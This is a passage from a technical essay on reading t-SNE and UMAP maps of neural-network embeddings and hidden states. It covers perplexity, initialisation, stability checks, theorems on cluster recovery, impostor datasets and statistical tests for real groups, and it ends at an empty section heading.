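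The program lowers C by gradient descent, which means moving every point a small step against the slope of the cost. For a point at position yᵢ, the slope is

4 · Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + Dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹

Two points attract each other when p is larger than q and repel when p is smaller. Each step also adds part of the previous step, a technique called momentum that speeds up the search. Van der Maaten and Hinton started with the points placed randomly in a tiny cloud and took 1,000 steps.

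For the first 50 of those steps they multiplied all the p values by 4, which is called early exaggeration. (Later programs typically multiply by 12 for 250 steps.) The q values still add up to 1, so close neighbours attract each other too strongly and contract into tight clumps. The empty space between the clumps lets them move into a better overall arrangement. The program then restores the true p values and the clumps spread out. The cost still has many local minima, so a different starting layout can lead to a different map.

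### What sizes, distances and clumps on a map mean

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* shows the consequences using data whose true shape is known. In one example, one round cluster is ten times as spread out as another, but t-SNE draws them at about the same size because its search for widths removes the difference in scale. The size of a cluster on the map is therefore not evidence of how varied its members are.

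Another example has three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At perplexity 50 the map shows this arrangement well, but at lower values the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities that Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson tried gave a good result. A point in a cluster of 50 has only 49 neighbours in its own cluster, so at perplexity 50 some of its affinity has to go to points in other clusters, and the distances between clusters then affect the table. A point in a cluster of 200 has enough neighbours within its own cluster. The equal distances on the StarCraft II map are therefore not evidence by themselves, even if we would expect them from the counts of neighbouring actions.

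The random cloud from the same article breaks into clumps at perplexity 2, but at perplexity 30 its points spread almost evenly, which is close to the truth for a round cloud in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 2, each point has strong ties to only about two others, and the general repulsion pushes these small chains of points apart. These false clumps are the most dangerous pitfall for someone looking for categories, and software offers little help with them. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) presents a tool that addresses most of the problems from the 2016 article but leaves clusters in random data to future work.

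The shapes in a t-SNE map can mislead too. In an example from the 2016 article, two groups of 75 points share a centre in 50 dimensions, and one group is 50 times tighter than the other. At perplexity 30, t-SNE correctly draws the tight group inside the loose one, but makes the tight group much too large. At perplexity 50, it draws the loose group as a ring, which a reader could easily mistake for a cycle in the data.

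These examples are artificial, but de Bodt and colleagues also state in their 2025 review that distances between clusters on a t-SNE or UMAP map do not indicate the distances in the original space. They advise removing the scale from the axes so that nobody tries to measure those distances. They also scored maps of four real datasets, made with the default settings of current software. The table gives the average share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that the map preserved, and the correlation between distances in the original space and on the map.

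| Dataset | Neighbours kept: PCA | t-SNE | UMAP | Correlation of distances: PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain cells | 2% | 46% | 25% | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Brain-organoid cells | 2% | 38% | 21% | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Human genotypes | 4% | 20% | 14% | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0% | 26% | 8% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

t-SNE keeps neighbours best on all four. Even so, in its best case more than half of the ten points closest to a given point on the map are not among its ten closest in the original space. A single pair of adjacent points is weak evidence that two actions are similar.

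t-SNE can also draw gaps between clusters when the data are continuous. The organoid cells come from tissue that developed over 120 days, and methods designed for continuous data show a gradual path from young to old. t-SNE, and to a lesser degree UMAP, emphasised separate clusters and did not show this path.

### Distance, scaling and prior PCA

The researcher first has to choose how to measure the distance between vectors. Euclidean distance, the usual default, depends on both the length and the direction of the vectors, while cosine distance depends only on direction. If all vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so both measures rank the neighbours identically. De Bodt and colleagues used this equivalence when they mapped the Wikipedia paragraphs, first scaling each vector of 768 numbers to length 1.

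There is a good case for using cosine distance with action embeddings. The length of an action's vector may depend on how often the action occurs, so a Euclidean map could group rare actions together just because they are rare. The choice is less clear for hidden states, because later layers may use the vector's length. If there is no strong reason to prefer either distance, it is best to draw a map with each.

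Scaling matters when a few numbers in the vector vary much more than the rest. Suppose one activation differs by 50 between two hidden states, while the other 255 differ by 1 each. The first contributes 2,500 to the squared distance and the others contribute 255 in total, so the map mostly shows one activation. Dividing each number by its standard deviation across the data, called standardising, prevents this, but it also gives a number that contains only noise the same weight as one that carries information. Activations from the same layer have comparable units, so it makes sense to leave them unscaled unless a check shows that a handful dominate.

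Many researchers run PCA first and pass only the leading components to t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 components to save time and suppress some noise. De Bodt and colleagues kept 50 for their two sets of cells, which preserved 62.6% of the variance in one and 60.2% in the other. They warn that this step can change the result, especially if it discards a lot of variance. A network may represent a category along a direction in which its states vary little, and PCA would remove that direction. Current programs can handle a hidden state of 256 numbers without PCA. Anyone who uses it should report how much variance remained.

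### Perplexity

Van der Maaten and Hinton called t-SNE "fairly robust" to changes in perplexity and gave 5 to 50 as typical values. *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud* notes that this range has no known theoretical basis. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) describes t-SNE as very sensitive to perplexity and prone to spurious clusters.

How much a t-SNE map varies between runs depends on the data and the perplexity. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson mapped points along a knotted loop five times at perplexity 2. Two maps showed a closed circle, and the other three had breaks in different places. Five runs at perplexity 50 looked identical apart from rotation and reflection.

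There is also some evidence that perplexities within the usual range can be too low for noisy data. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) ran t-SNE 40 times at each perplexity on interlinked circles with added noise. It scored the maps by trustworthiness, which measures whether neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the data. The best map had a perplexity of 40 when scored against the noisy data and 80 when scored against the clean circles, and only the map at 80 separated the circles. The proposed explanation is that small perplexities overfit the noise. Researchers don't have a clean version of real data to score against, so if they pick the best-scoring map, they will tend to choose too low a perplexity.

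*Towards a comprehensive visualization of structure in data* (2021) argues for much larger perplexities. On a dataset with a known structure, the whole arrangement appeared only at perplexities above 30% of the number of points. The failure with three clusters of 200 points each is consistent with this, since the highest perplexity there was 100, or 17% of the points. But *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* found no obvious setting that takes t-SNE smoothly from local detail to overall structure. A perplexity that high also makes t-SNE count outside points as neighbors of the members of every small group, so it might help show how a few big groups relate but is hardly suited to checking whether small groups exist.

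A researcher can't choose the perplexity by looking for the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence, because each perplexity produces a different table of affinities, and some tables are easier to match than others. *Automatic Selection of t-SNE Perplexity* (2017) proposes a criterion from statistical model selection, and its choices agreed with those of human experts on several datasets. But the experts chose maps that looked good to them, and a test for categories has to guard against that preference, so drawing the map at several perplexities is safer.

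### Initialisation and number of steps

Older t-SNE programs start from random positions, while many newer ones start from the first two principal components. UMAP starts from Laplacian eigenmaps, also called spectral initialisation. This method links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes coordinates that keep linked points close.

The choice of starting positions has a large effect on the map's overall arrangement. *Statistical embedding* (2021) reports experiments in which Kobak and Linderman ran t-SNE and UMAP from both random and informative starts. UMAP lost the large-scale structure as badly as t-SNE with a random start, and t-SNE preserved it as well as UMAP with an informative one. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. UMAP's optimisation makes local adjustments, so it largely preserves a good arrangement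 but can't recover one from a random start.

PCA does not always give a good enough starting layout. *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025) gives examples in which UMAP preserved the known structure with spectral initialisation but not with PCA. In *ActUp* (2023), neither t-SNE nor UMAP could unroll a rolled-up sheet of points once the researchers removed the spectral initialisation. PCA should work well if the first two components already show the main divisions, but spectral initialisation is better if the data are strongly curved.

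A poor starting layout can even create false groups. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a randomly initialised UMAP map of blood cells that split the natural killer cells into two groups on opposite sides of a large cluster, although the two groups shared many neighbours in the original data.

Starting t-SNE from PCA makes it reproducible, because the random seed no longer affects the starting positions. Twenty runs with different seeds then give essentially the same map even if the groups are fragile, so their agreement doesn't support claim 1, that the map shows stable groups. The main map should start from PCA, but a test of stability also needs random starts.

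When t-SNE starts from random positions, people often keep only one run. *The GALAH survey* (2017), which used t-SNE to find stars with similar chemical compositions, notes that the map differs slightly between runs and suggests keeping the one with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is a reasonable way to choose an illustration at a fixed perplexity, but readers need to know if the other runs show different groups.

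Stopping t-SNE too early can distort the map. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson stopped some runs after 10 to 120 steps and got clusters squeezed into lines or single dots. They found no number of steps that is always enough, and used 5,000 for most of their examples. If doubling the number of steps changes the groups, the first map was unfinished. De Bodt and colleagues recommend leaving technical settings such as step size at their defaults in most cases.

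### A protocol for large datasets

A widely used t-SNE protocol, published in 2019, comes from single-cell biology, where researchers map the gene activity of thousands or millions of cells. It has three main parts. The map starts from the first two principal components, scaled down to tiny values. The program computes the affinities once with a perplexity of 30 and once with a perplexity of 1% of the number of points, then averages the two sets. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, is either 200, the usual value at the time, or the number of points divided by 12, whichever is larger.

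The test that motivated the protocol used 15,500 artificial points of 15 types, grouped into three larger classes. With a random start and perplexity 30, t-SNE showed all 15 types but scattered them without regard to class. On average, only 23% of a type's four closest types in the original space were still among its four closest on the map. PCA kept all of these neighbouring types but hardly any of the individual points' neighbours. The full protocol arranged the types much better than default t-SNE and still showed all 15.

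It did less well with small groups. On a map of 27,499 cells from the mouse retina, the rare light-sensitive cells ended up in the middle, among very different cells. Rare groups contribute little variance, so the first two principal components may not separate them, and a high perplexity forces t-SNE to treat points from unrelated clusters as their neighbours. A hidden state that occurs only in unusual situations could be misplaced in the same way.

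De Bodt and colleagues partly support the protocol. They also recommend an informative initialisation, and they used PCA to initialise their own t-SNE maps, but with a single perplexity of 30. On the mouse brain cells, their map separated about a dozen families but did not show how these combine into three large classes. They note that a version of t-SNE with several perplexities partly solves this. PCA initialisation alone was therefore not enough there, which supports the protocol's use of combined affinities. One researcher worked on both the protocol and the review, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. Nothing in either suggests that the protocol makes distances on the map measurable.

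### A few hundred action types

The advice for thousands of cells doesn't apply to a map with one point for each type of action. With 500 actions, 1% of the points gives a perplexity of 5, so the protocol reduces to ordinary t-SNE with perplexity 30 and a PCA start. *Co-Embedding* (2021) uses a perplexity of 15 for fewer than 500 points, 30 for up to 8,000 and 60 beyond that in its own application. This rule of thumb is only a convenience, but 15 is a sensible starting value for a small map.

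The size of the expected groups matters more. The StarCraft II group of Marines, Marauders, Medivacs and Widow Mines has four members, so each has three neighbours within it. At perplexity 30, most of each member's affinity may have to go to actions outside the group, and the four can at best form a close patch inside a larger island. At perplexity 3 they could form their own island, but noise also forms small islands at such low values. t-SNE is therefore poorly suited to groups this small. A list of each action's nearest neighbours in the original space is better, and with a few hundred actions a person can read all of it.

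There is even less reason to draw a t-SNE map of the 12 pen strokes. The perplexity would have to be below 11, the number of other strokes, and there are only 66 distances between strokes, which fit in a small table.

Small maps do have one advantage. Each takes seconds to compute, so there is no excuse for not drawing a hundred of them.

### Many thousand hidden states

The first decision when mapping hidden states is which ones to include. At perplexity 30, the nearest neighbours of a state from a 200-step episode may all be the states just before and after it, and the map will then show one island per episode. Taking a few states, well apart in time, from many episodes reduces the problem. Five states from each of 2,000 episodes give 10,000 points, and no island of more than five points can then come from a single episode.

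A sample of this size also avoids the problems of very large maps. Far above 100,000 points, t-SNE with its older default settings tends to break continuous clusters into fragments and enlarge them until little white space remains. The 2019 protocol recommends mapping a sample of about 25,000 points, using that map to place the rest, and keeping the attraction between neighbours multiplied by about 4 until the end of the run. This continued exaggeration makes groups more compact, which helps if we already know they exist but is an odd choice for finding out whether they do. Mapping several separate random samples of 10,000 states is more informative, because it also shows whether the same groups appear with different points.

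### How UMAP differs

UMAP also begins with neighbours. It links each point to its nearest ones, 15 by default, and gives each link the weight

exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, so UMAP ties outliers to the rest even more firmly than t-SNE does. It then pulls linked points together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart.

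De Bodt and colleagues consider details such as the weights unimportant. They think the main difference is that UMAP's attraction is stronger relative to its repulsion, which produces tighter clusters with more space between them. In the 2019 tests, UMAP's maps resembled those of t-SNE with a constant exaggeration of about 4. UMAP's minimum distance setting also controls how tightly points can pack. Clearly separated clusters on a UMAP map are therefore weaker evidence of real gaps than they appear. The table above also shows that UMAP kept fewer of the nearest neighbours than t-SNE on every dataset.

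UMAP has a reputation for preserving overall structure better than t-SNE, but this advantage seems to come mostly from its starting positions. The journal version of *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* calls these default positions UMAP's main benefit and notes that the two methods perform similarly from the same start. Both methods can also produce false splits. *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization* used points from a three-dimensional model of a mammoth, which is a single connected object. Several popular methods split it into false clusters, and the t-SNE and UMAP maps barely resembled a mammoth.

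Some researchers show a UMAP map next to a t-SNE map as confirmation. Both methods work from the nearest neighbours in the same vectors, so they can make the same mistakes. Agreement between the maps therefore adds little evidence, though disagreement is a useful warning.

### Checking that the groups are stable

To support a claim that a map's groups are stable, a researcher has to choose the settings before seeing the category and then try to make the groups disappear. The following procedure does this with about 60 maps.

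1. **Fix the settings before colouring anything.** Write down which points to include, the distance measure, any scaling or prior PCA, the perplexity of the main map and the range to try. For 10,000 hidden states, the main map could use perplexity 30, with 10, 20, 50 and 100 as alternatives. For a few hundred actions, 15 and a range from 5 to 50 would be reasonable.

2. **Draw the main map in grey.** Begin with PCA and run it until more steps change nothing. Someone who doesn't know the categories then outlines the groups. A clustering program can do this too, as long as its settings are fixed in advance. It describes only the picture at this point, since de Bodt and colleagues rightly advise against using a two-dimensional map for further analysis of the data.

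3. **Vary the seed and the perplexity.** Ten random starts at each of five perplexities give 50 maps. Outline the groups on each one in the same way.

4. **Compare who is grouped with whom.** Positions, rotation and reflection have no meaning, so comparing the pictures by eye is not enough. A group of 40 points contains 780 pairs. If it splits into two halves of 20 on another map, only 380 pairs remain together, or 49%. Also count the outsiders that join the group, because a map that merges everything into one island would keep all 780 pairs.

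5. **Change the points.** Draw ten more maps, each from a fresh random 80% of the episodes or players, and compare the points they share with the main map. This can expose groups that depend on a few unusual episodes, which new seeds alone may miss. For a map of action types, retrain the embeddings on different halves of the records instead.

6. **Colour the maps and report all of them.** The main map can go in the text and the others in an appendix, along with the software version and the settings. If a group holds together at perplexities 20 to 50 but merges with its neighbour at 100, the report should state that range. A group of 60 points could be expected to merge at 100, since its members need more neighbours than it contains. A group of 2,000 that comes and goes between 20 and 50 has no such excuse.

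## Testing whether the groups exist in the original vectors

Even if a group still appears after every change of seed, perplexity and sample, its sharp edges may come from t-SNE. To support claim 2, that the original vectors form groups, a researcher has to measure the vectors themselves. Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE draws well-separated clusters as separate islands, but these proofs don't show that separate islands come from well-separated clusters.

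### What the theorems guarantee

The two main proofs concern early exaggeration, the opening phase in which the program multiplies all affinities by a constant α. *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) makes three assumptions. First, any two points in the same cluster have at least a tenth of the affinity they would have if each point spread its affinity evenly over its own cluster. Second, the product of α and the step size is within a certain range, which includes values around a tenth of the number of points. Third, all the points start very close together on the map. Under these assumptions, each cluster shrinks exponentially on the map to a size that depends on how much affinity its points have for other clusters, and it shrinks almost to a dot if they have almost none.

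This doesn't rule out two clusters shrinking to the same place, though Linderman and Steinerberger consider that extremely unlikely with a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, dealt with this case by tracking the centre of each cluster from step to step. Their conditions on the data depend on a number γ. Distances within a cluster have to be similar. If b is a typical squared distance in the cluster, no squared distance there may be below b/(1 + γ), and each point must have just over half of its cluster within a squared distance of b. Between two clusters, every squared distance has to be at least 1 + γ·ln n times the larger of their two values of b, where n is the number of points. With 10,000 points and γ = 0.1, that factor is 1.92, so points in different clusters must be at least 1.39 times as far apart as is typical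 within a cluster. If the data and settings meet the conditions, there is at least a 99% probability that, in the t-SNE plot, the points in every cluster are at most half as far from one another as from any point outside it.

Few real maps meet the conditions of either theorem. At perplexity 30, a point in a cluster of 500 has practically no affinity for most of the other 499, which breaks the assumption about affinities within a cluster. Arora and colleagues' theorem requires α to be far larger than k²√n·ln n and far smaller than n, where k is the number of clusters. For five clusters and 10,000 points, the lower limit is about 23,000, which is more than n, so no α qualifies. Programs typically use 12. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, also stress that the program continues for many steps after exaggeration ends, and in their examples the map changed considerably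 during those steps. However, Linderman and Steinerberger found that on 10,000 handwritten digits the early phase, run with their own settings, did essentially all the clustering and the later steps only rearranged the result.

The theorems explain why t-SNE so often finds compact clusters with clear gaps, but they apply only to data that have such clusters. They place no limit on how t-SNE may draw other data. Linderman and Steinerberger conclude that, for large α, k islands on the map mean exactly k clusters in the data. But they state this only for data already known to be clustered, and a reader of the map wants to find out whether the data are clustered.

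Even within the theory, a t-SNE island doesn't have to be a group that occupies its own region of the original space. Arora and colleagues proved that if two Gaussian clouds differ only in spread, with the same centre and one between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other, t-SNE can draw the narrower one as an island.

Li and Mossel studied which map has the lowest cost when the data has no groups. If all points are equally far apart, the lowest-cost map puts them all on the same spot. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly equally far apart, and their lowest-cost map packs almost all of them into a tiny region, at least if every point has the same fixed width. Plotting software enlarges such a map to fill the figure, and most points then lie next to a point that was originally far away.

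### The silhouette score and a constant that cancels

To discuss how strongly data are clustered, we need a measure. The silhouette score starts from groups that someone has already chosen. For each vector, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score of the vector is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the dataset is the average over all vectors. It ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, a value near 0 means that other groups are about as close as a vector's own, and a negative value means that the groups overlap or that many vectors are in the wrong one.

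Suppose the vectors form two groups, where any two vectors in the same group are 1 apart and any two in different groups are 3 apart. The silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67, which most people would call a clear separation.

Now add 99 to every squared distance. Within groups, 1 becomes 100, so the new distance is 10. Between groups, 9 becomes 108, and the new distance is 10.39. The silhouette score falls to 0.39/10.39 = 0.04, and by this measure the groups have all but vanished. Yet t-SNE draws the same map. To see why, add a constant C to every squared distance in the formula for the affinities:

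p(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + C) / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−(dᵢₖ² + C) / 2σᵢ²)

Every term in the numerator and denominator now contains the factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. With a width of 1, a neighbour in the same group originally has e^−0.5 / e^−4.5 = e⁴ ≈ 55 times the affinity of a point in the other group. After the change, the ratio is e^−50 / e^−54, which is still e⁴. The affinities are the same as before at every width, so the program also finds the same widths for a given perplexity. After that it uses only the affinities, so if it starts from the same positions, it takes exactly the same steps.

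You can build vectors with these distances by giving each vector an extra dimension of its own, in which it has the value √49.5 ≈ 7.04 and all the others have 0. Any two vectors then differ by about 7.04 in two more dimensions, which adds 49.5 + 49.5 = 99 to their squared distance.

### Impostor data

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that for any grouped dataset and any fraction ε, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original's and which has the same possible maps at every perplexity. The possible maps are all the layouts where gradient descent could settle. A map with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from vectors with a score of 0.9, 0.1 or 0.001.

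The same trick shows that a small change in the data can change the map completely. If we shrink all the distances in any dataset and then add a constant, we can make them as close to equal as we like. Every map that t-SNE can produce can therefore come from a dataset whose points are almost equally far apart. The researchers took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and got strikingly different maps depending on the changes.

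They also built an "impostor" of a standard dataset of 2,638 real blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They scaled the squared distances between cells down to a tiny range, added 1 to each, and used multidimensional scaling to construct vectors with these new distances. If the range is 0.01, for example, all distances lie between 1 and 1.005. The t-SNE map of the impostor was practically indistinguishable from that of the real cells, although the impostor had a much lower silhouette score and a much more uniform table of distances.

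Running PCA before t-SNE prevents the exact cancellation, because the extra dimensions affect which components PCA keeps. But with 1,000 points from two Gaussians in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar maps and very different silhouette scores after PCA.

High-dimensional data can come close to being an impostor without being deliberately constructed as one. The researchers drew points from two Gaussians in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. With each increase, the distances between points became more nearly equal, but the t-SNE maps stayed much the same.

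UMAP also produced a map of the impostor cells that looked broadly like its map of the real ones, though the clusters changed places. We would expect this because UMAP's link weights depend on the distance to a neighbour minus the distance to the nearest neighbour. A constant added to the squared distances cancels only roughly in this subtraction, though it would cancel exactly if added to the distances themselves.

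### Points that hide groups, and groups that hide outliers

t-SNE can also lose groups that are there. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters as expected. They then added one point at the mean of all the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. A PCA map of the same 401 points still showed both. The effect persisted with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

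The reason is the geometry of high dimensions. If each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, two points in the same cloud are about √4,000 ≈ 63 apart, but each is only about √2,000 ≈ 45 from the cloud's mean. As long as the two clouds are not too far apart, a point midway between them is therefore the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. A large share of the other points' affinity goes to this middle point, which weakens the affinities within each cloud.

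A real dataset could conceivably contain such a point by accident, such as the hidden state from a blank or average input. Researchers can check by counting, for each vector, how many of the others have it among their nearest neighbours. If one vector is among the nearest neighbours of most of the others, they can redraw the map without it.

A larger test used 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model. The researchers made 220 artificial points by averaging cluster centres with random articles, to link articles on different topics. Adding these points roughly halved the silhouette score of the topics on the t-SNE map. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not cause a similar drop.

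It is a problem that the outliers were harmless, because it means that t-SNE hid them among the articles. Averaging the affinities ties even an isolated vector to some group. Bergam and colleagues measured how far an outlier stands apart by dividing its distance from the rest of the data by the diameter of the rest. They proved that on a t-SNE map of many points this ratio can't exceed about 3.3, however extreme the outlier is in the original data. In their experiments it rarely exceeded 0.2.

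Their practical example is a set of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. All 50 frauds were outliers in the original 30 dimensions. PCA kept most of them apart from the legitimate records, while t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP also hides outliers, and tends to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE leaves them at the edge. UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single added point, but several such points could still change the shape of its clusters. Anyone who outlines a cluster in a plot should therefore check whether each member's nearest neighbours in the original space are close, because the cluster may include vectors that belong to no group.

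### Strength, existence and the case for ignoring a constant

These results show that a t-SNE map can't reveal how strongly the original vectors are clustered. The theorem covers every grouped dataset and every perplexity.

Whether a map can reveal that groups exist is less settled. The impostor of a clustered dataset always keeps a silhouette score above 0, so its groups are faint but present. The proof that an added point can make grouped and ungrouped data indistinguishable covers only a perplexity of 1, which nobody would choose. The proof uses one dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 and another with a score of 0, and at that perplexity the added point receives all of the affinity. At ordinary perplexities, real groups have been shown to disappear only in experiments on a handful of datasets. Likewise, t-SNE has been observed, but not proved, to draw islands where the data have no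 groups, as with the random cloud that broke into clumps at very low perplexity. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) cites further reports of this kind.

Adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change their order, so each vector has the same nearest neighbours in the impostor as in the original. If a researcher uses t-SNE to claim only that Marines and Medivacs are among each other's nearest neighbours, the impostor doesn't count against that claim.

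Ignoring the constant can even be an advantage, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, because noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Suppose our two groups, with distances of 1 within groups and 3 between them, are in 10,000 dimensions, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.07 in each. The noise adds about 10,000 × 2 × 0.07² = 98 to each squared distance, varying by only about 1.4 from pair to pair. A silhouette score of 0.04 would then understate the real separation, while t-SNE would remove the noise. The benefit shrinks in fewer dimensions. For a hidden state of 256 numbers, noise of standard deviation 0.44 adds the same amount on average, but the amount varies by about 9 from pair to pair. The squared distances between and within groups differ by only 8, so the noise would change many points' nearest neighbours.

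Groups can also be distinct when the silhouette score is low. Suppose two round Gaussian clouds in 10,000 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 10 apart. They hardly overlap along the line between their centres, so a linear probe could tell them apart almost without error. But two points are about 141.4 apart if they belong to the same cloud and 141.8 if they don't, which gives a silhouette score of 0.0025. Arora and colleagues proved that t-SNE succeeds on roughly this kind of data. Apart from constants and logarithms, the separation they require grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, which is 10 here. So we can't reject claim 2 just because the score is close to 0.

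### The dispute over maps of single cells

In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared t-SNE and UMAP maps of several cell datasets with the original gene measurements. They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map and in the original space, then scored the difference between the two lists from 0 to 1, where 1 means no overlap. The average was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. They also picked small sets of cells that were equally close to one another in the original space, and other sets that were equally far apart. Both kinds of set were scattered in the same way on the map.

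In "The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics", Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in any shape they chose. In their best-known example, a map shaped like an elephant preserved the distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that t-SNE and UMAP maps are counterproductive even for exploration, and recommended methods designed for specific questions, applied in the original space where possible.

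Lause, Berens and Kobak (*The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, 2024) reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion. They argued that Chari and Pachter had measured only distances, which t-SNE doesn't try to preserve. On the t-SNE and UMAP maps, a cell's neighbours correctly indicated its type more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% on the PCA and elephant maps. The t-SNE and UMAP maps also kept more than 15% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, while the other two kept less than 5%. The elephant result is therefore a good reason to distrust the distances on a map, but not the neighbourhoods.

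Lause and colleagues also found that cell types had a much higher silhouette score on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original gene space. They took this to suggest that distances in that high-dimensional space are misleading and that a map may be better if it doesn't preserve them. Bergam and colleagues call the same increase exaggeration. It makes the cell types easier to see if they are real, but makes arbitrary distinctions look natural if someone created the types by dividing a continuum.

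The labels in these datasets came from clustering, so they can't show which of these is the case. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells with known types and got the same results. But they built separate types into the simulation, so it can show whether t-SNE finds existing groups but not whether it invents new ones. Testing that would require simulating cells that vary continuously.

The two sides disagree less about claim 2 than their papers' titles suggest. Lause and colleagues accept that the maps distort distances, advise against using them for quantitative analysis, and say any insight from a map should be validated in the high-dimensional data. The two sides still disagree about whether the maps are worth drawing even for exploration.

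### Comparing the vectors with data that have no groups

Running a clustering program on the original vectors is not enough to test whether the groups exist there. De Bodt and colleagues note that clustering also involves subjective choices and can distort data more than a map does, because it forces every vector into a discrete group. The k-means algorithm, for example, divides the data into k groups around k centres. If we set k to two, it returns two groups, whatever the data look like.

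A clustering program and a t-SNE map can agree even if the groups don't exist in the original vectors. Chari and Pachter point out that common software packages for cell data pass the same list of nearest neighbours to both, so the two tend to show the same groups even if the list is misleading. Linderman and Steinerberger give a similar warning about spectral clustering, because t-SNE behaves like a spectral method during early exaggeration.

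A silhouette score alone can't show whether the groups exist either. If we draw numbers from a single bell curve, which has no groups, and split them at the mean, the two halves have a silhouette score of about 0.55. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.5 as reasonable evidence of structure. The distinct clouds in 10,000 dimensions scored 0.0025. No fixed threshold can classify both cases correctly, so we need to know what score the same procedure would give on comparable data without groups.

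The simplest comparison is with a single Gaussian cloud that has the same mean and covariance as the real vectors. The covariance records how much the vectors vary in each direction, so the cloud is as long, wide and flat as the real data but has only one centre. The test goes as follows:

1. Choose the clustering method and the number of groups, cluster the real vectors and compute their silhouette score.
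2. Draw 999 artificial datasets from the Gaussian, each with as many vectors as the real one.
3. Cluster every artificial dataset in the same way and compute its score.
4. Count how many of them score at least as high as the real data. If 9 do, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01.

For the numbers from the bell curve, the artificial datasets would also score about 0.55, so the apparent groups would fail the test. For the two clouds in 10,000 dimensions, the artificial datasets would score about 0.0017. The difference from 0.0025 is small, but with 10,000 vectors the score would vary much less than that between artificial datasets, so the groups would pass.

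The artificial vectors are independent of one another, so the real ones should be as close to independent as possible. For hidden states, this again means taking only a few from each episode.

It also helps to draw a t-SNE map of one or two of the artificial datasets, using exactly the same settings as the main map. If they break into islands too, the islands on the main map are very little evidence of real groups. This check takes a few minutes and is probably the most persuasive one for a sceptical reader.

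### Continuous bands and the gap statistic

Data that pass the Gaussian test are not a single Gaussian cloud, but they may still have no groups. Suppose the vectors lie evenly along a straight band. Cutting the band in half leaves 25% of its variance within the halves, compared with 36% for a bell curve, so the band looks more clustered by this measure even though it has no gap. Hidden states that track progress through a task could easily form such a band.

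The gap statistic, which Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2001, uses evenly spread data as its reference. Let W(k) be the sum of squared distances from the vectors to the centres of their groups, after clustering into k groups. W(k) falls as k rises, even in data without groups, so the statistic compares it with the fall in reference data:

Gap(k) = average of ln W(k) over the reference datasets − ln W(k) for the real data

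The reference datasets are drawn uniformly from a box that encloses the real vectors and is usually aligned with their principal components. The estimated number of groups is the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus a margin for random variation in the reference data. This estimate can be 1, whereas the silhouette score needs at least two groups.

For data on a line, splitting the uniform reference in two leaves 25% of W. Splitting two equal groups with centres six standard deviations apart leaves 10%, so the gap rises by ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.92 from k = 1 to k = 2, and the rule correctly rejects a single group. Splitting a bell curve leaves 36%, so the gap falls by 0.37 and the rule keeps one group. For an evenly spread band, the gap barely changes, and the rule again keeps one group.

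The gap statistic is less convincing with hundreds of dimensions. Almost all of the volume of a 256-dimensional box lies near its faces, far from the real vectors, so reference points drawn from the box are unrealistic. Using only the first ten or so principal components can help, but it may lose a distinction that accounts for little variance. The statistic can also indicate several groups along a horseshoe-shaped band that has no gaps, because a box around the band is mostly empty.

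### Testing groups on the data that defined them

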